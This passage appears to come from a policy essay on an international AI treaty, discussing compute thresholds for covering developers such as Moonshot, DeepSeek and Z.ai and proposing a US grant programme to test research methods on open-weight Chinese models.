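The treaty would have to set the threshold low enough to cover the developers most likely to be the weakest link. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose a systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of Kimi K2.6, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 are slightly lower. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover all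 three models, but 10²⁵ would not. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so governments would have to lower the threshold regularly.

Even without a treaty, the United States can make its research easier for Chinese developers to use. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so American researchers can download them and test new methods on them without asking permission. An American grant programme could require these tests and pay researchers to publish working code with their results. That would cost far less than the original research, and Chinese developers would no longer have to find out for themselves whether a method works on their models.
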